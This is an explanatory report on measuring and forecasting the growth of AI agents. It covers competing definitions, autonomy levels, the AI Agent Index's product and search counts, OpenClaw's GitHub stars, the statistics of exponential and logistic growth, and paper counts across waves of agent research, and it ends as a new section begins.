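# The growth of AI agents: measuring and forecasting the rise in research, products, use and capability

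## What counts as an AI agent, and how growth is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several actions with limited human involvement. Most of today's agents combine a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, with software that lets the model search the web, edit files, run code or operate other programs. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in widely differing senses since the 1970s (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Developers have released agents built on language models since early 2023, and many companies now sell them. OpenAI's Operator, which works a web browser for its user, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, both came out in early 2025.

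Researchers, companies and governments have published many figures on the growth of AI agents. Some count products, papers or users, and others track how hard a task an agent can finish. To interpret a figure, readers need to know what its makers counted as an agent and which claims about growth it can support.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns text into more text and does nothing else. A developer makes an agent out of it by adding a harness, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lays out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

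1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as an instruction to run a certain command and report the output.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message for the user in place of another tool call.

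Some harnesses ask the user's permission at the third step before running a sensitive tool, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues note in *Agentic Much?* (2026). The harness keeps earlier calls and results in the prompt, which gives the agent a short-term memory but makes the prompt longer with every pass. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

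Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who wants to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and the amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. With the employee's consent, it reads the policy, adjusts its plan and carries on. A model without tools could read the receipts, but the employee would have to submit the claim.

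Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. This makes agents hard to count, because the same model can be used in many products, and the same product can have access to different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

### Why the count depends on the definition

Programmers now more or less define an agent by the loop it runs. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defined an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups.

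Outside that circle there is much less agreement. Lassiter and Bent, writing a year later, still found no standard definition, and they quote differing ones from two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a model direct its own process and its use of tools. A fixed script that pays the same invoice every month could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's, because no model decides anything. Regulators have not settled the matter either. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reviewed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found technical inaccuracies in each definition.

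Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, took a more useful route. They compared seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from a 1995 textbook, and drew four properties out of them:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. It depends on how much the system can do there, and on whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world.
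- **Goal complexity** runs from a single aim pursued directly to aims that the system must break into many subgoals and balance against one another.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks and settings in which the system works well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy and generality, since it affects nothing beyond the game. A Waymo self-driving car gets 2 for generality and 4 for everything else. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot from 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for goal complexity and generality. These grades are judgements, and the scale has no agreed point at which a system becomes an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel exclude systems that have no goal or no influence on any environment, but ChatGPT-3.5 would still qualify,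 so anyone counting agents has to pick a stricter cut-off.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent products, set explicit criteria for inclusion. A system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product with a large audience or a significant developer. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. By comparison, the public directory AIAgentsList.com has over 600 entries. The catalogue's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), listed 67 systems under broader criteria. Because the criteria differ, plotting 67 for 2024 and 30 for 2025 would wrongly suggest that the number of agents had fallen by more than half.

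### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment at a distance. For language-model agents, both that framework and the Index use a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which goes by the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues work one request through all five levels, a question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and hold the model, the tools and the computer fixed:

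- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent divide up a shared plan and work in parallel, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take over.
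- **Level 4, approver.** The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it needs something like a password, or a sign-off on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly states that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, and that access to more tools does not by itself increase autonomy.

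One product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. They included only products that reached at least level 2, which they equated with "intermediate autonomy" on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. That match is debatable, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a system that does most tasks independently but needs human input for critical decisions, which sounds closer to level 3. A stricter reading might have shortened the list.

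An agent's level of autonomy also depends on its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. A count of products would miss a shift like this because it can happen without any new product.

### Attention, research, supply, use and capability

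People who say agents are growing may mean any of five things. Each has its own proxy, a countable stand-in for what we want to know.

| What grows | Usual proxy | How the proxy can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Search volume | News and advertising drive it, and people who search may never use an agent |
| Research | Papers and patents that mention agents | It rises when researchers relabel work they were already doing |
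| Supply | Product releases, tools published for agents | A release may have no users |
| Use | Usage logs, traces in public code, business surveys | Logs usually cover one company, and survey respondents differ on what "agent" means |
| Capability | Benchmark scores, length of task completed | Test conditions are tidier than real work |

Staufer and colleagues open their catalogue with a chart that combines new Google search terms, the number of papers on Google Scholar that mention "AI agent" or "agentic AI", and the running total of product releases. The caption presents all three as growing interest. All three rose in 2025, but only the search terms measure interest in the ordinary sense, and none measures use.

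How people use agents can also differ from what agents are capable of. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's own records from around the same period, the median turn, meaning the work Claude Code does before it stops or the user interrupts, took about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic infers that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. That may well be right, but the size of the gap means little, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR measures the time a person would need and Anthropic measures the time the software runs. A faster model would do the same work in shorter turns.

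### Exponential growth and the test for acceleration

The usual first model for a fast-growing quantity is exponential growth, in which the quantity rises by the same percentage in every period:

y = A·e^(kt)

Here A is the value at the start, t is time, e is the constant 2.718… and k is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time the quantity takes to reach 2A. Setting A·e^(kT) = 2A gives e^(kT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. T does not depend on A, so at a given k, going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as long as going from one million to two million.

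Suppose a directory of agent tools grows from 1,000 entries one January to 8,000 the next. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so the directory has doubled three times in twelve months, or once every four months. Using the formula, k = ln 8 / 12, or about 0.173 per month, which gives the same doubling time of 0.693 / 0.173, or about 4 months. The directory grew by about 19% a month.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into ln y = ln A + kt, which is a straight line with slope k. This is why analysts plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On a linear scale, the same series looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, and the point where it seems to take off moves whenever someone extends the chart by a year.

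Two readings are not enough to establish exponential growth. A directory that added about 583 entries every month would also go from 1,000 to 8,000 in a year. Monthly counts are needed to tell the difference, because exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while steady additions produce a curve that flattens.

It is easy to mistake a steep curve for an accelerating one. Under exponential growth the amount added per unit of time is k·y, so the additions grow in step with the total even though k never changes. Acceleration in the stricter sense means that k itself rises. The doubling time then gets shorter, and the line on the logarithmic scale bends upward. Two invented series show how little the yearly additions reveal:

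| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady series, total | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 512,000 |
| Added in the year | | 7,000 | 56,000 | 448,000 |
| Multiple of the year before | | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slowing series, total | 1,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Added in the year | | 7,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| Multiple of the year before | | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Additions increase every year in both series. The steady series grows at a constant rate, but growth in the other slows, with its doubling time rising from 4 months to 5.2 and then 7.6 months.

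Casper and colleagues reported that developers were deploying agentic systems "at a steadily increasing rate", with about half of their 67 systems dating from the second half of 2024. This is correct if "rate" means deployments per month, but it isn't evidence that the growth rate k rose. Under steady exponential growth, half of all releases to date always come from the latest doubling period, so their finding is consistent with a constant doubling time of six months. A running total like theirs also cannot fall, even in a year with very few releases.

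### Counts, shares and the logistic curve

A count can rise just because the population it is drawn from grows. Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and estimated in February 2026 that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had adopted one. A count of adopting projects would rise as GitHub grows, even if agents became no more popular with developers. A share removes that effect but hides the scale, since 25% could mean 250 projects or 250,000.

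A share also cannot exceed 100%. A share of 22.2% can double twice, to 88.8%, but not a third time. Exponential growth in a share must therefore end eventually, and a slowdown near 100% doesn't necessarily mean that interest has fallen.

The logistic curve describes growth of this kind:

y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and t₀ is the time when y reaches half of K. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k·(1 − y/K). While y is small, this is almost k, and the curve looks exponential. The rate falls to half of k at the halfway point and to nearly zero close to the ceiling. Monthly additions keep increasing until the halfway point, even though the percentage rate is already falling.

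If a share starts at 1%, with the same k as in the directory example and a ceiling of 100%, logistic growth takes it to 7.5% after one year, 39% after two and 84% after three. The exponential formula gives 8%, 64% and an impossible 512%. After one year the two results differ by only half a percentage point, while the range that Robbes and colleagues give for adoption on GitHub is more than six points wide. Data from early in the curve therefore cannot show where the ceiling lies. For a share, the ceiling is at most 100%, and lower if some projects never adopt agents. For the number of papers, or the length of task an agent can complete, nobody knows the ceiling, K, in advance, and a forecaster who fits a logistic curve well before the halfway point is mostly guessing it.

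## The AI Agent Index: product releases and search interest

Both editions of the AI Agent Index, the first from early 2025 and the second from February 2026, reported that the release of new agents was speeding up. The second edition also tracked how often people searched for the products. Its data support the claim that the supply of agents grew quickly, but do not establish that growth accelerated. They are also weaker evidence about public interest than they appear.

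### How 95 candidates became 30 products

To find candidates for the second edition, Staufer and colleagues put questions to research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as which agents were currently the most significant. This produced 95 names. They compared the list with the 2024 edition, a leaderboard at Princeton and a public directory, and asked two experts on the Chinese market to look for gaps. They then judged each candidate as it stood on 31 December 2025, against three sets of criteria:

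- **Agency.** The product had to meet every part of the definition described earlier.
- **Impact.** One sign of importance was enough: 10,000 Google searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments.
- **Practicality.** The product had to be public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills.

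Thirty products met the index's criteria for inclusion. Twelve, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, are chat applications with tools. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, operate a web browser, phone or desktop. The other 13, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up agents for jobs like sales and customer support.

The impact criteria favour large companies. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent ranks almost last among the candidates in search volume but qualifies because Alibaba is large, while a start-up's product has to attract searches or stars. The practicality criteria exclude agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code is included because it can do other work through code. The 30 products are therefore a sample of prominent general-purpose agents, and they reflect little of the growth in coding tools, which are a large part of the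 market.

### The release curve

Of the 30 products, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. That count includes older products that were updated, so the Index's chart of first releases is a better guide to launches. It begins with four chat products, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, followed a little later by enterprise platforms from IBM, Salesforce, SAP and Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Code, first released on 24 February 2025, is thirteenth, and the remaining 17 products came out later that year.

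No month has more than four releases, so a single launch can visibly change the shape of the curve. Staufer and colleagues describe a surge in late 2024 and 2025, and the AI Agent Index's summary page, *Further Details*, makes a stronger claim: "Agent releases are accelerating".

The order of releases allows a rough check of whether the number of products began doubling faster. If the count starts with ChatGPT alone in November 2022, the total went from 1 to 13 in about 27 months, which is 3.7 doublings, or one every 7 months. If it starts at the end of 2022 with both ChatGPT and Perplexity, the doubling time is nearly 10 months. The total then rose from 13 in late February 2025 to 30 at the end of the year, which is 1.2 doublings in ten months, or one every 8 to 9 months. These estimates are crude because there are so few products, but they show no sign that the growth rate rose.

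Staufer and colleagues date ChatGPT to 2022, although it gained its agentic features later. In the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues left out any system without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT with GPT-4o, so by their standard ChatGPT was not an agent even in 2024. If the chart dated each product from the day it first qualified as an agent, several early points would move to the right, and the curve would start later and climb more steeply. In this respect the Index understates recent growth.

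### Products that disappeared

A larger error is probably in the opposite direction. Staufer and colleagues chose products that were prominent in December 2025 and then looked up their release dates, so they could not have selected an agent that launched in 2023 and failed in 2024. This is survivorship bias, which occurs when a sample includes only survivors and so misrepresents the whole original group.

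Suppose developers launch 20 agents every year, and half of the agents on sale disappear in each later year. At the end of 2025, a cataloguer would find 20 agents from 2025, 10 from 2024 and 5 from 2023. Launches would appear to double every year even though they were constant. In general, if launches grow by a factor g each year and a share s of products survives each year, the catalogue shows growth by a factor of g/s. An 8.5-month doubling time corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year. With a survival rate of one half, the true factor would be only about 1.3. That survival rate is invented, and the real one can't be estimated from the Index because it contains no discontinued products.

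Some prominent agents appear in neither edition of the index. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, was one of the best-known agents of early 2025, but it was released that January, too late for the 2024 edition. Later that year OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT Agent, and Operator is not among the 95 candidates for the second edition. AutoGPT, which drew enormous attention from programmers in 2023, is also absent from both editions. Casper and colleagues classed it as a development framework, and by 2025 it was near the bottom of the candidates in search volume.

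The search for candidates also leaned towards recent products. Staufer and colleagues asked all three research tools which major new agents had "come to the market in 2024 and 2025". They also asked about current agents in general, and the comparison with older lists will have caught some omissions. Still, because the list came partly from a question about those two years, it is poor evidence that most agents were released then.

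### From 67 systems to 30

The first edition covers 67 systems and the second covers 30, because the first had broader criteria. Casper and colleagues included 18 systems from academic groups, along with robotics systems and some products that leading companies had announced but not yet deployed. Fifty systems specialised in software engineering or computer use, and many of these would not meet the second edition's requirement that a system be a general-purpose product that works off the shelf. Staufer and colleagues wanted to cover fewer systems in greater depth, and recorded 45 fields of information for each instead of 33.

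The rules also changed in the other direction. Casper and colleagues rejected IBM's watsonx as insufficiently agentic, but a year later IBM's watsonx Orchestrate was among the 30 agents in the index. Its place in the release order dates it to before February 2025. IBM may have improved the product between the two assessments, or the two teams may have assessed different parts of the watsonx range.

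Of the 30 products that qualified for the second edition at the end of 2025, 12 were already available before Claude Code came out in February. The rise from 12 to 30 is a better estimate of growth in 2025 than the fall from 67 to 30 because both counts use the same rules, although survivorship bias inflates it by an unknown amount.

### Directories and relabelled software

Broader counts are much larger. The directory AIAgentsList.com has over 600 entries, and thousands of vendors advertise agents. In June 2025, Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, estimated that only about 130 of these vendors sold real agents. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, then at most about 6.5% of the vendors sold what Gartner considers an agent.

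Gartner calls the rest "agent washing", the rebranding of existing products that lack substantial agentic capabilities. These products include chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (older software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes). A vendor that renames its chatbot an agent adds one to the count of agents without releasing anything new, and if many vendors do so in the same year, the result looks like a wave of launches.

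Outsiders can't check Gartner's figure of 130 or repeat the count a year later, because its announcement did not list the vendors that passed. ITPro's *The tech industry is becoming swamped with agentic AI solutions* gives the figure as 130 products, but Gartner counted vendors, and one vendor can sell several agents. The same article reports a later Gartner warning that the market had too many agent products and was heading for consolidation. If that happens, mergers and withdrawals will account for much of the change in the market, and lists of surviving products won't record them.

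Commercial directories are poor sources for tracking agent launches over time. AI Agent Rank counts 29 agents launched in the second quarter of 2025 and only 4 in the fourth, a drop of 86%. This more likely reflects a difference in how the directory's editors covered the two quarters than a real fall in launches. The directory also lists Devin, a coding agent, among the three most notable launches of the second quarter, although Casper and colleagues had already named it as a real-world product in an edition of the AI Agent Index that closed in December 2024.

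The Index counts 30 prominent products, Gartner counts 130 genuine vendors, and the directory counts 600 entries listed as agents. These figures measure different things, and measuring a trend requires the same count, made in the same way, at two dates.

### How the Index measured searches

Staufer and colleagues used Google searches as a sign of public interest. They built the figures in four steps:

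1. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model with web access, for a short description of each product.
2. They gave the description back to GPT-5.2 and asked for search terms that people would use for that product and no other. The rules called for company and product names together, the product name alone if it was distinctive, and the company name with a type of product, as in "perplexity browser".
3. They looked up how often people had searched for each term in Ahrefs, a commercial service that estimates monthly Google searches.
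4. They used the top five terms for each product in 2025.

For Claude Code, this gave a peak of 348,625 monthly searches, about 35 times the 10,000 needed to qualify. This figure is only approximate, because Ahrefs estimates search volumes and a different choice of terms would give a different result. It also includes repeat searches by the same person. A regular user who types "claude code" every workday to reach the product's website adds about 20 searches a month, even though their interest isn't new.

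Some of the search terms are doubtful. The instructions to GPT-5.2 gave "windsurf" as an example of an unambiguous product name, but windsurfing is also a water sport, which may help explain why the coding tool Windsurf ranks ninth among all the candidates in search volume. Another example assigned "openai coding agent" to ChatGPT Agent, though OpenAI's coding agent is Codex. Searches for ChatGPT and Gemini, at the top of the ranking, are weak evidence of interest in agents, because most people who search for them probably want a chatbot. Search volume can also understate interest in enterprise products. Companies buy them through sales teams, and an agent inside a larger product may have no name that anyone would search for, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge.

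These volumes helped determine which products entered the Index. The bars in the paper's opening chart instead show the number of *new search terms* each month, with each term counted once no matter how many people search for it.

New products raise the number of search terms almost automatically. Perplexity's release of Comet added three, "perplexity comet", "comet browser" and "perplexity comet browser", regardless of how many people searched for them. The bars and the release curve in the same chart therefore partly show the same thing. A better measure of interest would track the combined search volume of a fixed set of terms, including "ai agent", which the instructions excluded as too general to identify a product.

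### GitHub stars and the case of OpenClaw

For open-source software, the Index also used GitHub stars. A star is a public bookmark that any GitHub user can give a project with one click, without installing the software. Users who lose interest usually leave their stars in place. Claude Code's repository had 50,700 stars in 2025.

The second edition closed at the end of 2025, just before the largest surge of attention for any agent so far. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers first published it in November 2025, but it is not among the 95 candidates under any of its names. By mid-February 2026 it had 224,000 GitHub stars, more than the Linux kernel (Tianzhou, *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*). About a week later it passed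 250,000 and overtook React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages (Tianzhou, *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*). A writer on DEV Community noted that OpenClaw reached 247,000 stars in about 100 days, while React took 13 years to reach 243,000. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

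People can star a project without using it. The previous record for gaining stars fastest belonged to 996.ICU, a 2019 protest by Chinese developers against long working hours. It had no program to run, and people starred it to show support. Many of OpenClaw's stars no doubt came from users, but we can't tell from the count alone how many came from spectators.

OpenClaw also shows that a running total can keep rising while monthly gains fall. The later counts come from ClawBeat, a news site with machine-written summaries, so they are approximate. *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) puts OpenClaw at roughly 389,000 stars in early September, and *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) puts it at over 390,000 in early October. The project gained more than 60,000 stars a month up to the end of February and about 22,000 a month over the following half-year. It seems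 to have gained very few in September.

Press coverage followed the same course. When the developers released OpenClaw 2.0 on 31 August, 钛媒体's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里*, an article in the Chinese trade press, said the craze for the "lobster", OpenClaw's nickname in China, was long over. Yet work on the software had grown. According to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), 933 people contributed to the release, 569 of them for the first time. The release included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all those in the project's history. Attention had faded while development grew, which is a good reason not to use one as a proxy for the other.

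InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the new version simplified installation, which had been hard for beginners, and added features for teams. The headline of an interview with the project's chief architect, summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), suggests that the project was trying to attract large companies by November 2026. ClawBeat's October summary reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent had built similar background agents into their own products. People who use those agents have no reason to search for OpenClaw or give it a star, so part of the apparent loss of interest may be users moving to other suppliers.

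Some of the attention went to a rival, Hermes Agent, from the developer Nous Research. It rose from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in the six months to September, doubling about every five weeks. Extending OpenClaw's curve from February would have greatly overestimated its growth, but a forecast that treated its slowdown as the end of interest in personal agents would have missed the rise of Hermes.

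### What a register would need to record

Most of these problems come from using a list of current products to reconstruct history. A register updated as events happened would avoid them, provided it recorded more than names and launch dates.

| Entry in the register | Error it would prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inclusion rules, with the date of each change | Taking a change of rules for a change in the market | 67 systems in one edition, 30 in the next |
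| Date of first release, and date the product first met the definition of an agent | Counting an old chatbot as an early agent, or relabelled software as a new one | ChatGPT, which the Index dates to 2022 |
| Separate dates for preview and general release | Shifting launches by months | Claude Code, February and May 2025 |
| Former names and mergers | Counting one product several times | OpenClaw, earlier Clawdbot and Moltbot |
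| Date of withdrawal, and the reason | Survivorship bias | Operator |
| Date on which the product entered the register | Taking a late discovery for a late launch | OpenClaw, public in 2025 but not a candidate that year |

OpenClaw's name changes also complicate the search data. Its developers renamed it twice in January 2026, after Anthropic raised concerns that "Clawdbot" was too close to "Claude", according to ClawBeat's *Why OpenClaw Hype Faded* (2026). A count of new search terms would therefore include OpenClaw three times, and figures for "OpenClaw" alone would leave out searches for its two earlier names.

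A record of launches and withdrawals would let analysts calculate the number of agents on the market at the end of a year by taking the number at the start, adding launches and subtracting withdrawals. They could also see the difference in turnover between a year with 100 launches and 90 withdrawals and a year with 10 launches and no withdrawals, both of which add 10 agents to the total.

Someone would have to maintain such a register. Casper and colleagues suggested that regulators or standards bodies take over indices like theirs and link them to registries of AI models. Volunteers can learn only a limited amount by asking companies. The share of developers who replied to a request for corrections fell from 36% in the first edition to 23% in the second, in which only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attributed the drop to the absence of academic groups,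 which had been more willing to answer. Companies also have more reason to publicise a launch than a closure, so whoever keeps the register would have to check regularly that every product still exists.

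## Research papers and patents about agents

In the 2025 Index, Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers on Google Scholar mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. Research on agents has clearly grown, but a keyword count also rises when researchers publish more papers of every kind or adopt a new word for work they were already doing.

### What the Google Scholar count implies

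If growth was steady, we can estimate its rate by comparing one year with the five before it. Suppose the number of papers triples every year, starting from 1 in 2020. The total for 2020 to 2024 would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and 2025 would have 243, almost exactly twice as many. The finding therefore implies that the number of papers roughly tripled each year, doubling about every 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3).

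The ratio is not evidence of whether growth was steady or accelerating, because it combines all the earlier years into one total. If researchers had published 20 papers a year from 2020 to 2024 and then 200 in 2025, the ratio would also be two, despite a tenfold jump in the last year. If nearly all the earlier papers dated from 2024, the rise in 2025 would be little more than twofold.

The AI Agent Index's website words the finding differently, saying that papers in 2025 "exceeded the total from all prior years combined". A quantity that doubles every year fits that description, since 16 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. Both statements can be true of the same data, but a reader would infer a doubling time of 12 months or less from the website alone and 7.6 months or less from the paper alone.

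Either version is hard to check. The chart's caption refers readers to an appendix on public interest, which covers Google search terms and GitHub stars but not the Google Scholar query. Outsiders therefore don't know the date of the search, whether it covered titles or full texts, or whether it included the patents and bare citations that Google Scholar can also return. Staufer and colleagues label the axis from 200 to 1,700 papers a year, which seems low for a search engine that covers full texts. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a literature review, found 3,331 records for 2021 to 2025 in Scopus, a curated database, by searching only titles, abstracts and keywords. That review may have used broader search terms, but the gap suggests that the Index's search was restricted in some way, perhaps to titles. A restricted search can still show a trend if others can repeat it.

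### Three sources of growth

Leaving aside papers that use a keyword in some other sense, the number of papers containing it is a product of three things:

keyword papers = all papers × share on the subject × share of those that use the keyword

The terms are multiplied together, so their growth factors are too. A threefold rise could come from three times as many papers overall, three times as much interest in agents, the adoption of a new word, or any mixture of these.

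The first term is the easiest to measure. arXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and most work on AI appears there. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore grew by a factor of 1.96 in two years, or 1.4 a year. If the number of papers containing a keyword triples in a year while total submissions grow by a factor of 1.4, the keyword's share of papers grows by a factor of about 2.1. The share then doubles in 11 months, while the number of keyword papers doubles in 7.6 months.

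1.4 may not be the right divisor, because it includes a surge in 2026 that came after the Index's count and was mostly outside computer science. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, measured arXiv's growth by field, comparing the first nine months of each year. The right-hand column below shows what would remain of a threefold rise in 2025 after dividing by this growth.

| Papers used as the denominator | Growth in 2025 | Rise in the keyword's share |
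|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv | 16.9% | 2.6-fold |
| Computer science | 23.9% | 2.4-fold |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 40.5% | 2.1-fold |

Sources disagree even about the growth of a single arXiv category, cs.AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, a newsletter issue on AI in science, relays arXiv's figure that cs.AI grew about sixfold in two years. 闻乐 (2026) gives more than sixfold, compared with about a doubling for other categories. Contaldi's growth rates imply that cs.AI only doubled over the same period. Cross-listing may explain the difference. Contaldi counts every paper listed under cs.AI, including those with a different main category. If arXiv counted only papers with cs.AI as their main category, much of the sixfold rise could come from authors changing which main category they choose.

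The choice of denominator greatly affects the result. The category around agents grew sixfold in two years, or about 2.45-fold a year, so a threefold rise in agent research in one year increased its share of that category by a factor of only about 1.2. Its share of AI research as a whole rose much more rapidly.

### Earlier waves of agent research

Agent research had already been through two booms before language models. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, traced those two and the language-model wave in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, with data they last refreshed in May 2026. For each wave, they counted the computer-science works that matched a chosen search phrase each year and divided by that year's total of computer-science works.

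The first wave began in the 1990s, when researchers wanted programs by different makers to negotiate with one another. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined an agent communication language in which each message had a type, such as a request or a proposal, and formal conditions for sending it. The standard was complex and poorly suited to the web, where servers treat each request separately. The second wave followed a 2001 proposal by Tim Berners-Lee and two co-authors for a "Semantic Web", whose pages would carry machine-readable descriptions. An agent could then arrange a medical appointment, for example, by reasoning over data from several sites. Adding the descriptions was expensive, and few website owners had reason to pay for it.

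| Wave | Search phrase | Works per 100,000 in computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Agent communication languages | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 at the peak in 2003 |
| Semantic web services | "semantic web service" | 142.5 at the peak in 2008 |
| Agents built on language models | "agentic AI" | 272.7 in 2025, 806.6 in January–May 2026 |

The last figure is 0.8% of all computer-science works. The share nearly tripled between the middle of 2025 and the middle of the 2026 window, about eight and a half months, so it doubled about every 5.4 months. This is faster than the Google Scholar count, even though the share already excludes the overall growth of computer science, but I would treat this rate with caution.

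The newest months are the least complete in any database. If OpenAlex adds preprints sooner than conference proceedings, and agent papers are more often preprints than other papers are, the share of agent papers will look too high until the proceedings are added. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that OpenAlex dates a work by the first version it finds, so its series can run about a year ahead of others.

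The phrases also differ in breadth. "Agentic AI" names a whole field, while an agent communication language is one component of a system. Papers on the Model Context Protocol, the 2024 standard through which agents connect to outside tools, might be a fairer match for the first wave. Petrova and colleagues note that the broader terms "intelligent agent" and "multi-agent system" have drawn substantial research interest for over two decades, so agent research continued between the peaks. They also ran two alternative searches for each wave. The peaks moved by at most a few years, but the figure for early 2026 ranged from 680 to 1,444 per 100,000, depending on the phrase.

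The term "agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023. A search for it misses most earlier work on language-model agents, so the resulting counts start too low and rise too steeply. For this reason, Petrova and colleagues included "LLM agent" among their alternative searches.

Dividing the number of agent papers by the number of all papers can itself introduce errors. The number of computer-science works in OpenAlex jumps from 154,000 in 2001 to 294,000 in 2002 because the database lacks many earlier conference proceedings. The small denominator inflates the share of agent papers in every year before 2002. Without a correction, the first wave would seem to peak in 1999.

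The second wave shows that growth in research papers is not a reliable sign of practical success. By 2006 Berners-Lee and his colleagues had conceded that their idea "remains largely unrealised", but the share of papers on semantic web services kept rising for another two years.

### Changing words and false matches

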